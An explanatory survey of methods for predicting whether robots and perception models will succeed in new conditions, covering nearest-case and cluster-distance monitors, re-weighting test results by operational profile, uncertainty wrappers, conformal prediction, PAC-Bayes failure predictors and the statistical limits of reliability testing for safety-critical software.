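*Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) compares situations by which of the robot's design assumptions hold. Software checks, for instance, whether the camera image is free of noise and whether the robot moves straight when it should. Each check produces a number, and two situations are close if their numbers are similar. Other checks measure progress, such as average speed.

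The method then finds the nearest past situations and measures how much longer the robot took than planned in each. Suppose a robot has used 50 seconds of a 200-second limit and has 100 seconds of planned work left. Three past cases took 1.1, 1.2 and 2 times as long as planned from that point, which would give total times of 160, 170 and 250 seconds. If their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the estimated chance of finishing in time is 0.5 + 0.3, or 80%.

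In one test, Cao and colleagues used a simulated robot that had to reach its charger. They recorded attempts in two mazes and tested the predictions in two others, for which a record based on location would have had no data. In each maze, the number of violated assumptions correlated with the time taken (0.78 to 0.89). When they added camera noise midway through an attempt, the predicted chance of success fell immediately if it was based only on the assumption checks, but took much longer to fall if it was based on progress.

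The method failed when conditions were outside the record. After the team damaged the robot's steering more severely than in any recorded attempt, the checks detected the problem, but the prediction stayed optimistic for a long time. The weights of the nearest cases always add up to 1, however distant those cases are, whereas a kernel estimate would have moved towards its prior.

For the first minute of a block-sorting task, a person moved each block just as a real robot arm reached for it. The check for moving objects didn't work, so the predictor that used only assumption checks kept forecasting success. The progress checks detected the problem within 30 to 40 seconds. Writing all these checks took a lot of work. For the charger task, the self-assessment software had over 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the robot's control software.

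### Distance to past successes

Work from 2025 and 2026 often measures distance in the features of a large neural network, but compares the present state only with successful attempts. Agia tested features from the robot's own controller and from two networks pretrained on images. The score was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state is from the average successful one, relative to the usual variation in each direction:

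d = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)].

z is the list of features for the current state, μ is their average over successful attempts, and Σ describes how the features vary together. The monitor adds up the scores during an episode and raises a warning when the total passes a threshold. Agia tried other distances and found this one the most stable.

A single average can be misleading if there are several ways to succeed. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tests a method that reduces the number of features, sorts states from successful attempts into 64 clusters and measures a new state's distance to the nearest cluster centre. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) uses a version of this method as a baseline. Comparing a state with 64 centres is also faster than comparing it with every past state.

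Leaving out failures makes the data easier to collect. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* describes an earlier study in which a robot needed about 2,000 attempts to learn to classify its failures. But a distance to past successes measures how unfamiliar a state is, and can't by itself give a success probability. The delivery robot has succeeded 30 times at narrow, dim doors, so another such door would look familiar. Estimating its chance of success there at 60% requires also counting its 20 failures at those doors.

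Failures are also less informative when the record is short. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) trained monitors on a controller's internal features, using at most 11 failures on one real-robot task and 14 on another. The best monitor had an AUROC of 0.84, but with so few attempts the interval ran from 0.64 to 1.00.

To test whether the small number of attempts was the problem, the team cut a simulated dataset to the same size. One kind of monitor still reached a median AUROC of 0.86 to 1.00 on the simulated data, compared with 0.70 and 0.60 on the two real tasks. The simulated robot kept going until time ran out, so about 65% of the images from its failed attempts came after the failure had begun. On the real robot, an operator stopped failing attempts early, so the record included only about two seconds of each failure.

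## Success rates by operating condition, and prediction for new conditions

An engineer can divide the possible situations into regions and use each region's past success rate as the estimate for any new case in it. A past attempt counts fully if it lies in the same region as the new case and not at all otherwise, whereas a kernel's weight fades with distance. Regional rates can also predict the average success rate in a new place where the same situations occur in different proportions.

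### Three kinds of doorway

Suppose the delivery robot's 1,000 attempts fall into three regions, and the robot is about to move to a hospital with more narrow doors:

| Kind of door | Attempts | Successes | Task failures | Collisions | Share in tests | Share in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 700 | 693 (99%) | 5 | 2 | 70% | 40% |
| Narrow, well lit | 250 | 227 (90.8%) | 19 | 4 | 25% | 40% |
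| Narrow, dim | 50 | 30 (60%) | 14 | 6 | 5% | 20% |

The predicted average for the hospital is

predicted success = sum over regions of (share in operation) × (success rate in tests),

which gives 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.908 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88. The same sum with collision rates gives 3.2%, compared with 1.2% in the tests. To get these figures, someone has to count the hospital's doors, but nobody has to run the robot there.

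The prediction is less certain than the test result, mainly because a fifth of the hospital's doors are of a kind the robot has tried only 50 times. The prediction's 95% margin of error is about ±3.1 percentage points, compared with ±1.2 for the tests.

Software engineers call the list of shares an operational profile. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same weighted sum to driverless cars, treating each kind of traffic scenario as a region. Developers can then test dangerous scenarios far more often than they occur on the road and correct for this with the weights. Without weights, the number of faults found in testing is a poor measure of risk. The paper cites a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

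### A thousand regions in simulation

In the 2019 experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, the simulated robot moved 5 inches forward or back every second for up to 100 seconds. Runs varied in the obstacle's speed (0 to 10 inches per second), the time it started moving (0 to 10 seconds) and the distance to the goal (0 to 50 inches). The team divided each range into ten equal intervals, giving 1,000 regions, and spread its 100,000 test runs evenly over them.

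The team then predicted the results for four new settings: near goals (up to 30 inches), far goals (30 to 50 inches), far goals with mostly slow obstacles, and mostly slow obstacles with goals clustered around 35 inches. They checked each prediction with another 100,000 runs. Every predicted rate of success, task failure and harmful failure was within two percentage points of the observed rate.

The test averages would have given much worse predictions. Every collision in the tests happened with a goal at least 38.47 inches away. Since 40% of the test goals were beyond 30 inches, the overall collision rate of 5.47% corresponds to about 13.7% for those goals (5.47 / 0.4) and zero for nearer ones.

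Predictions were less accurate for the settings with slow obstacles. A region's success rate comes from runs spread evenly across it, but new runs may cluster in one part. The slowest region covered obstacle speeds from 0 to 1 inch per second, and task failures occurred only at speeds up to 0.80. In the slow settings, the team drew speeds from a normal distribution and set negative values to zero, which should have put about 7% of the runs at exactly zero, the edge of that region. Smaller regions would reduce such errors, but each would need its own tests.

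The experiment shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. The team made and checked the predictions in the same simulator, and knew exactly how often each situation would occur. Nobody knows those frequencies exactly for a real building or road.

### Limiting one input

Because all the collisions had distant goals, O'Brien and colleagues added a "safety function" that capped the goal distance given to the network at 37.97 inches, half an inch less than the distance to the nearest goal that had led to a collision. The robot still had to reach the original goal to succeed.

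In 100,000 new runs under the test conditions, harmful failures fell from 5.47% to 0.007%. Task failures rose slightly, from 4.18% to 4.81%, and successes rose from 90.35% to 95.19%. The cap made the network hold the robot back until the obstacle had passed. The network then kept moving the robot forward, often past the capped goal to the real one. O'Brien and colleagues expect safety functions in general to reduce harm, but not to increase success.

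Training penalized a collision (−50 points) more than it rewarded reaching the goal (+30), but the network still learned to move too early. Capping an input was simpler than finding better rewards, and an engineer can see exactly what the cap does. But the cap works only if the tests found the dangerous region.

### What re-weighting assumes

O'Brien and colleagues assume that the state includes every variable that affects the outcome, that the frequencies in testing and in use are known, and that every region contains at least one test. If the hospital's doors have stiffer hinges than those tested, the 90.8% rate for narrow, well-lit doors may no longer apply, and changing the weights will not correct it.

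*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of change, including changes in the starting state, how the surroundings behave, what the sensors report and how the controller's software runs. Re-weighting suits changes in the starting state, but problems can arise if the old tests include no starts similar to the new ones. This may happen in the paper's example, where an agent that used to start at the bottom of a grid starts on its right side instead. The other kinds of change can alter the success rate within a region, unless the record includes the variable that changed.

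Conditions can also change during an attempt. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot controllers, therefore tests conditions set before a run separately from those that change during it. If someone starts closing the door as the robot drives through, the doorway's width at the start is a poor predictor of success.

How often each condition occurs is sometimes easy to find out. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using weather records to predict how a vision system tested in Palo Alto would do in Seattle. *CORA* (2026), which concerns agents that operate phone apps, weights each test case by its app's share of recent use divided by that app's share of the tests. Test cases from an app with 20% of the use and 1% of the tests would each get a weight of 20, so a few cases could dominate the result. *CORA* limits the weights to prevent this, and does not claim that the weighted version keeps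 the full statistical guarantee. The frequencies of conditions change over time, for example because of roadworks. Zhao and colleagues list such changes as an open problem for driverless cars.

When only the frequencies of the operating conditions change, re-weighting can work well. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) tested it on a model that predicts a robot's next state, with an error range meant to contain the true result 90% of the time. As the test conditions shifted, the share of results inside the range fell from 90.2% to 55.0%. Weights estimated from data brought it back to 90.9%, but the ranges became about 8% wider and the estimate depended more on fewer test cases.

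The hardest assumption to satisfy is often that every region has been tested. Three variables with ten intervals each make 1,000 regions, but six make a million, ten times the number of runs in the 2019 experiment. Engineers therefore have to choose which variables to use. In *RoboLab*, for example, success often required the camera on the robot's wrist to stay close to its usual position, while the position of the external camera mattered less and lighting hardly mattered. Dividing those tests by lighting would leave fewer runs in each region without improving the predictions much.

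### Choosing conditions for pedestrian detection

In *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021) developed a way to choose the variables automatically. They tested a pedestrian detector on 10,000 images from American roads and recorded which pedestrians it missed. For each pedestrian, they also recorded features such as the weather, the time of day, the brightness of the image and whether the person was in the road.

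Their method picks one feature at a time, using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A feature's score is

information about detection failures − information shared with each feature already chosen.

The subtraction avoids choosing two features that mean nearly the same thing. Time of day can help predict failures, but a dark image already suggests night. Brightness ranked first, followed by whether the pedestrian was in the road and the type of scene (city street, residential or highway). Time of day ranked fifth.

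To decide how many features to keep, the team repeatedly split the test data in half and used one half to predict the detection rate in the other. Keeping the top three features gave the smallest average error, 0.63 percentage points. These features were brightness, with ten levels, position, with two, and scene type, with three, which together made 60 regions. If a region had no test data, the team assumed that the detector would miss every pedestrian there.

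They used this table to predict detection rates for small and large groups of pedestrians by day and by night in 70,000 other images from the same collection. The actual rates ranged from 47% to 87%. Predictions were off by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points for pedestrians outside the road and by 2 to 5 points for those in the road. The largest error was for large groups in the road at night, a category with only one image.

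All the predictions for pedestrians in the road were too low. The test data contained only 484 such pedestrians, compared with 11,169 outside the road, so more of their regions had no data and were counted as certain failures. Counting empty regions as failures is cautious, but it doesn't protect against wrong rates in regions that do have data.

That problem appeared when the team applied the table to two other image collections. The predictions were mostly off by around 10 points. Detection was better than predicted in JAAD, which was recorded in North America and Europe, and worse in Cityscapes, which was recorded in German cities. Brightness, scene and position don't capture differences between cameras or how they are mounted, and nothing in the table indicated whether a prediction would be too high or too low.

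The table is also better suited to predicting an average success rate than to warning a driver, because the car may not know which conditions apply. It can measure brightness, but it can't account for a pedestrian it hasn't detected.

### Regions inside the network

*Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction* (O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022) removes the need to label such conditions by dividing up the network's internal features instead. It uses a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether feature 812 is above 0.3. Each final group, called a leaf, is a region with its own rate of correct answers.

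A tree assigns every input to a leaf, even an unfamiliar one. The team therefore records the lowest and highest test values of each feature used to reach a leaf. If a new image falls outside any of these ranges, its outcome is "unknown". To predict performance in a new place, they run unlabelled images from there through the network and use the share that lands in each leaf as that leaf's weight.

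The tests covered 15 combinations of network and new image collection, with images of pedestrians, skin cancer, and animals versus objects. In one case, the tree predicted failure for 10% of the images and an unknown outcome for 11%, and the true failure rate was 12%. The true rate was between the predicted failure rate and the sum of the predicted failure and unknown rates in every case except those of one network on the animal images.

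The paper reports that the tree gave the best predictions in 13 of the 15 cases. Six of those were the animal images, where the 2021 method couldn't be used because the labels it needs were missing. In the other nine cases, the tree predicted better than the 2021 method in seven if unknown outcomes counted as correct, but in only three, with one tie, if they counted as failures. For the animal images, counting unknown outcomes as failures always gave better predictions. The changes in those images were large, and included photographs taken at night and images at a third of the original resolution. The share of unknown outcomes is therefore a useful warning, but it is hard to convert into a failure rate.

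The tree was less helpful for individual images. Compared with keeping every image, rejecting those in leaves where most answers had been wrong improved the score in only five of the 15 cases. When conditions changed a lot, most errors came from images outside the tested ranges, and this test treated the answers for those images as correct.

The tree also can't detect the glass door from the earlier example, because it relies on the same features as the network.

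### Uncertainty wrappers

Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, developed a related method that divides cases by conditions people can understand. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced the uncertainty wrapper, a separate program that estimates the chance that a trained model's output is wrong. It doesn't need the model's internal features.

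The wrapper measures quality factors that can make an input harder to interpret, such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens. A decision tree uses these factors to group inputs with similar error rates into leaves. Engineers then count the model's errors in each leaf on new data and calculate an upper limit for that leaf's true error rate at a chosen confidence level. A separate check estimates whether the input is within the model's intended scope.

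*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) illustrates this with a wrapper for recognizing traffic signs in Germany. In Mannheim, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.3% in dry weather and 2.1% in rain. In New York, the limit is 100% even in dry weather, because the tests provide no evidence about American signs.

Quality factors can come from sensors that the model doesn't use, such as an ultrasonic sensor that detects glass doors. But someone has to think of each factor and find a way to measure it. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applies the method to numerical medical data rather than images.

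### Combining successive frames

A car's camera captures the same traffic sign in many frames as the car approaches, and combining the frames can improve both the classification of the sign and the estimate of how reliable that classification is. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested this on 1,307 image series from German roads. They added nine effects to the images, including rain, haze, motion blur and a steamed-up lens, and based the combinations on historical weather and street locations. When they split the data, they kept all frames from a series together.

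The network misread 7.89% of single frames. A majority vote over the frames seen so far reduced the average error to 5.57%, and to 3.69% by the tenth frame. The team then compared rules for estimating the chance that the vote was wrong. The example column in the table shows each rule's result when the error estimates for three successive frames are 5%, 20% and 10%.

| Rule for the combined estimate | Example | Brier score | Part due to overconfidence |
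|---|---|---|---|
| Use the latest frame | 10% | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Multiply the estimates | 0.1% | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Take the lowest | 5% | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Take the highest | 20% | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| New decision tree using the series | Depends on the leaf | 0.0356 | 0 |

Always predicting the average error rate would give a Brier score of 0.0526. Multiplying the estimates is correct only if errors in successive frames are independent, which they are not when a dirty lens affects every frame. Taking the highest estimate almost never understates the risk, but it overstates it so much that it does worse than always predicting the average.

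The new tree used the original quality factors and four facts about the series: the share of frames that agreed with the vote, the total certainty of those frames, the number of frames, and the number of different answers. The share of agreeing frames and their total certainty were enough to reach the best score. For 65.9% of cases, the tree put an upper limit of 0.72% on the error rate, at 99.9% confidence.

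Such a limit is too low if the calculation treated the calibration frames as independent. Every leaf had at least 200 frames, but the frames came from only 392 original series, each of which the team reused with 28 combinations of weather and other problems. The study also left out the scope check and used only images from within the intended scope, so it doesn't show how well a wrapper recognizes unsuitable conditions.

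### Jumps between leaves

Dividing cases into regions makes the estimated error rate jump at the boundaries. In an example by Gerber and colleagues, the estimate goes from 10% to 60% when a factor rises from 4.49 to 4.52, crossing a boundary at 4.5. Each figure may be correct as the average for its region, but the risk is unlikely to change so much between two nearly identical cases. A monitor that relied on the estimate could switch back and forth because of small measurement errors.

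The team compared an ordinary decision tree with five smoother alternatives, using a pedestrian detector and about two million simulated cases. A random forest averages the estimates of many trees whose boundaries lie in different places. Fuzzy and soft trees let a case near a boundary belong partly to both sides. Fuzzy forests and bagged soft trees average several such trees.

| Method | Brier score | Part due to miscalibration |
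|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 0.122 | 0.0007 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.113 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.123 |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.138 | 0.134 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Bagged soft trees | 0.163 | 0.163 |

All the alternatives gave smoother estimates, but only the random forest had a better Brier score than the ordinary tree. Gerber and colleagues conclude that the forest is less attractive in many cases because it is much more miscalibrated and overconfident.

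However, the miscalibration figures may be misleading. Measuring miscalibration requires grouping cases with the same estimate and comparing that estimate with the group's error rate. A smooth method gives almost every case its own estimate, so most groups contain only one case. The error rate of such a group is either 0 or 1, which makes even a good estimate look badly calibrated. This would explain why almost all of the soft trees' score counts as miscalibration. Grouping similar estimates together would give a fairer comparison. The overall Brier scores don't have this problem, and the ordinary tree still scores better than all the fuzzy and soft methods.

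### Predicting conditions without trials

Re-weighting test results cannot predict the success rate under a new condition if no test covers that condition. Research from 2025 and 2026 tries to make up for the missing tests with generated images or videos.

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, used an image generator to edit photographs of a robot arm's workspace, for example by adding a person or changing the color of the table. They then measured how far the controller's features for each edited image were from its features for the training images. As Garg and colleagues did with confidence scores, they chose a threshold so that the share of images above it under normal conditions matched the failure rate under those conditions. They used the share of edited images above that threshold as the predicted failure rate.

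The predictions were tested for two controllers in twelve conditions, with at least 20 real trials of each. Both controllers succeeded in about 65% of trials under normal conditions. Changing the height of the table by a few centimetres cut one controller's success rate to about 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference. The method predicted that table height would matter much more. On average, the predicted success rates were off by 10 percentage points for one controller and 19 for the other. With only 20 trials, chance alone can easily shift a measured rate by 10 points, so the accuracy of the predictions is uncertain.

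Using real photographs of the new conditions instead of edited ones didn't help. The average errors were 20 and 21 points, although there were only about 20 photographs per condition, compared with 100 edited images. Unrealistic edits are therefore probably not the only source of error. The method can also be wrong because an unfamiliar image doesn't always lead to failure. It can't predict the effect of a change that leaves the image the same, such as a heavier object.

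A video world model can simulate the whole attempt by generating what the cameras would show after each action. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) found that success rates in generated videos correlated strongly with real ones when the background changed or distracting objects appeared. With unfamiliar objects, every controller did badly, which made them harder to compare. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with real results across tasks and environments.

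Predicted success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. If three controllers succeed in 50%, 60% and 70% of real attempts and the video model predicts 70%, 80% and 90%, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is 20 percentage points too high. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) found that the video models it used for comparison often overestimated success, and it names failures that depend on contact between objects as a remaining weakness. A generated video might, for example, show the delivery robot slipping past a door frame that it would hit in reality.

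Zhao and colleagues propose comparing failure rates on the road and in simulation before relying on simulated tests. In their hypothetical example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates are within two percentage points of each other. The confidence here is only 83%, so the simulator fails the check. An improved version with 58 near-misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) passes. But if failures are very rare, a small road sample will probably contain none, and a simulator that never produces those failures could pass.

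## How many past cases are needed

The delivery robot collided in 6 of its 50 attempts at narrow, dim doors, a rate of 12%. The true rate could be higher, because 50 attempts can go well by luck. An upper confidence bound allows for this by using a method that gives a limit above the true failure rate in a stated share of uses, usually 95%.

For outcomes that either are failures or aren't, the exact version is the Clopper-Pearson bound. After k failures in n independent attempts, it is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance:

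sum from i = 0 to k of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick which i attempts fail. If the true rate were any higher, so few failures would be even less likely.

| Kind of door | Attempts | Collisions | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 700 | 2 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Narrow, well lit | 250 | 4 | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| Narrow, dim | 50 | 6 | 12% | 22% |
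| All | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% | 1.9% |

With no failures, the formula simplifies to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Tests of physical robots commonly use 20 trials. If there are no failures in 20 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 14%. With no failures in 100 trials, it is 3%.

Comparing two controllers also takes more trials than most tests include. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two controllers at serving a pancake, with one succeeding in 15 of 18 attempts (83%) and the other in 11 of 17 (65%). They calculated an 11% chance that the second was actually better. With ten times as many trials and the same percentages, there would be almost no doubt that the first was better.

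### The price of a bound for each region

A controller must complete 2,995 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. One failure raises the number to 4,742, and a second raises it to about 6,300. The controller has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 2,000 attempts, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 without a failure, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance.

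The past attempts must be independent of each other, which successive camera frames are not. They must also come from the current version of the controller, in conditions like those it will face.

An engineer who wants the same bound in each of 1,000 regions needs about 3 million clean trials in total. Each bound still has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so up to 50 of them could be wrong on average. For 95% confidence that all 1,000 bounds hold at once, each region needs 9,899 clean trials, which brings the total to about 9.9 million.

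O'Brien and colleagues' simulated robot had only about 100 test runs in each of its 1,000 regions. A region with no failures in 100 runs could still have a failure rate of nearly 3%. The team predicted the overall rates accurately anyway, because chance errors in different regions partly cancel in an average. A robot about to act in one particular region needs an estimate for that region alone, which doesn't benefit from this averaging.

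### Limits that more data can't remove

Regions combine different states, so an engineer might prefer a confidence interval for the success probability p(s) at each individual state. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves that such intervals stay wide however long the record is, unless the engineer assumes something about how p(s) varies between states.

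Suppose the robot has a 60% chance of success at every door. In a second hypothetical world, 60% of exact states always lead to success and the other 40% always lead to failure, mixed so finely that the outcome in one state doesn't help predict the outcome in a neighbouring one. No two doors are identical in every measurement, so the robot never meets the same exact state twice, and both worlds produce the same kind of record. An interval that is valid in both worlds must therefore contain 60% for the first and usually 0% or 100%, whichever is correct, for the second.

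Barber requires the intervals to contain the true success probability for only 95% of new cases, averaged over states. Even so, their average width must be at least 94 percentage points if the success probability is 60% in every state, and at least 30 points if it is 97% in every state. These minimums are the same for any number of past attempts.

Kernel estimates avoid this limit by assuming that similar states have similar chances of success. If p(s) changes with the state no faster than some fixed rate, the error of the best estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/(2 + d)), where d is the number of variables in the state. Halving the error then takes 2^(2 + d) times as many attempts, which is 8 times as many with one variable, 32 with three and 4,096 with ten. Halving the error of a single average takes only four times as many.

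### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no such assumption, but its basic guarantee holds only on average. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a simple version that splits the record in two. Suppose engineers want to predict how long the delivery robot will take to get through a door:

1. They train a model to predict the time, using one part of the record.
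2. They run the model on 99 other attempts and note how far off each prediction was.
3. They sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest, say 4 seconds. In general, for n attempts and a target of 1 − α, they take number (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. At a new door, the model predicts 12 seconds, so they report a range of 8 to 16 seconds.

If the new attempt comes from the same conditions as the 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th among the 100 errors. The new error therefore has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the original 99. This works even if the model is poor, although the ranges will then be wide. With fewer than 19 attempts in step 2, the method can't give a finite range at 95%.

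The 95% is an average over all the doors the robot might encounter. Narrow, dim doors make up 5% of the attempts, so the ranges could be wrong at every one of them and still be right 95% of the time overall. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but never for those under 25.

It is also an average over the sets of 99 attempts that the engineers might have collected. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows how far the true error rate for one set can exceed the target. With 99 attempts and a target error of 5%, the engineers can be 95% confident only that the true error rate for their own set is at most 9%. This is the same as the Clopper-Pearson bound for 4 failures in 99 trials.

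For a yes-or-no outcome, conformal prediction returns "success", "failure" or both. If the robot succeeds at a door 60% of the time, a 95% guarantee will usually require the answer "both", which doesn't help decide whether to let it try. The method is more useful for predicting quantities such as time, or for setting alarm thresholds in robot monitors.

Vovk and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, prove that no method can give a useful guarantee at every input without assumptions about the data. If inputs never repeat exactly, any method that is right 95% of the time at each input, whatever the data look like, must give infinitely wide ranges. For yes-or-no outcomes, it must include each answer in its prediction at least 95% of the time, however unlikely that answer is.

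Guarantees for groups are possible because new cases from the same group keep arriving. Vovk's method sets a separate threshold for each category of case, and Lei and Wasserman's sets one for each region of the input space. Each group therefore needs its own data, with at least 19 cases for a 95% guarantee and 999 for 99.9%.

The engineer has to choose the groups in advance. Barber and colleagues found that a 95% guarantee for every possible group that makes up at least 10% of cases requires ranges essentially as wide as 99.5% ranges for every case. Later methods allow more flexible choices. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers groups that overlap, such as narrow doors and dim doors, and *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) covers a chosen set of changes in how often each condition occurs.

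A high average still limits how often the ranges can be wrong for most inputs. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, shows that if ranges are right 95% of the time on average, at least 90% of inputs have ranges that are right at least half the time. If more than 10% of inputs had ranges that were wrong more than half the time, those inputs alone would push the average error rate above 5%. If the engineer also knows that the rate varies little between inputs, with a variance of 0.01, the guaranteed minimum for 90% of inputs rises from 50% to 65%. The first calculation also applies to success rates, so a controller that fails in 5% of attempts can have a failure probability above 50% in at most 10% of the situations it meets.

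### A failure predictor with proven limits

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022), Farid, Snyder and colleagues trained neural networks to warn that a robot was about to fail, and proved limits on how often the warnings would be wrong. For a drone avoiding obstacles, they used 10,000 simulated environments to prepare the network and another 10,000 to refine it and calculate the limit. For a robot arm picking up a mug, they used 5,000 for each stage.

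| Task | Controller's failure rate | Proven limit on wrong predictions | Wrong in simulation | Wrong on real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, scattered obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 in 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 in 15 |
| Arm, best controller | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 in 30 |
| Arm, middle controller | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 in 30 |
| Arm, worst controller | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 in 30 |

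A wrong prediction is either a missed failure or a false alarm. The limits are fairly close to the error rates in simulation, but some are not very impressive, because always predicting success for the best arm controller would be wrong only 12.4% of the time.

The limit comes from a branch of learning theory called PAC-Bayes:

limit = error in training + √([KL + ln(2√N/δ)] / 2N).

N is the number of environments in the second stage, and δ is the accepted chance that those environments are misleading. KL measures how far the second stage moved the network from its starting point. With 10,000 environments and δ = 0.05, the margin added to the training error would be two percentage points even if the network hadn't moved. Reducing that margin to a tenth of a point would take about 5.7 million environments.

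In a simplified example by Farid and colleagues, failures occur in 12.5% of cases, and the predictor with the fewest errors never predicts failure. They therefore derived separate limits on the share of failures missed and the share of successes that trigger false alarms. Giving missed failures more weight in training lowers the first but raises the second. When they tested the drone predictors in 20,000 more simulated environments, both error rates were close to their limits.

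In the drone's 30 real flights, the predictors caught all 11 failures and raised three false alarms. Eleven failures are too few to show that misses are rare, since the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is still 24%. The proof also assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones, so it doesn't cover the move from simulation to a real room.

Unlike basic conformal prediction, this method gives a guarantee for the particular dataset the engineers collected, with a stated chance of being wrong, but it needs more data. The number of failures in the data also matters. A controller that fails in 25% of attempts produces 1,000 failures in 4,000 attempts, while one that fails in 0.1% needs a million attempts to produce as many. Farid and colleagues name difficulty with controllers that succeed 99.9% of the time as a limitation of their approach, and of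 statistical approaches in general.

### Failures too rare to test for

Software that can kill people may have to fail far less often than once in 1,000 uses. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running continuously. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that testing can't establish reliability at this level.

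Using two separately written programs reduces the testing needed only if their failures are known to be independent. Suppose each program fails once in 1,000 uses, which would take about 3,000 failure-free trials per program to confirm. If they fail independently, both will fail together only once in a million uses. But Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. Both programs might fail on the same difficult input, and confirming that this almost never happens would take as much testing as confirming the same failure rate for a single program.

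Littlewood and Strigini made a similar argument in the same year. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but it acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

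Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to driverless cars in a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing that a driverless car is at least as safe would take 275 million miles without a fatality. Showing that it is 20% safer, while allowing for some fatalities, would take about 5 billion miles.

### Counting evidence from before the test

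These calculations ignore everything engineers knew about the car before its first mile. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) includes that knowledge through conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only a limited prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the car already meets its design target. The method then uses whichever probability distribution consistent with that belief leads to the most cautious conclusion.

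Let θ be the prior confidence that the fatality rate is at most the design target ε. After n miles without a fatality, the confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Suppose a car is designed to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor starts out 90% confident that it meets this target. Reaching 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers then takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. The clean miles only need to roughly double the odds, from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. If the assessor starts out 10% confident, it takes 476 million miles, more than RAND's figure.

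The saving depends almost entirely on whether the initial 90% confidence is justified. An assessor who is 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than people is already at least 90% sure that it is as safe as people, and the 69 million miles add only five percentage points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple backup system, such as one that stops the car safely, because engineers can verify it more thoroughly than a neural network.

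Their method can also require much more testing than RAND's. If the car were 20% safer than human drivers, RAND's 5 billion miles would produce about 43 fatalities. With that many fatalities, their method requires 79 billion miles to support the same claim. Without further evidence, an assessor cannot justify a claim stricter than the design target, however many miles the car drives without a fatality.

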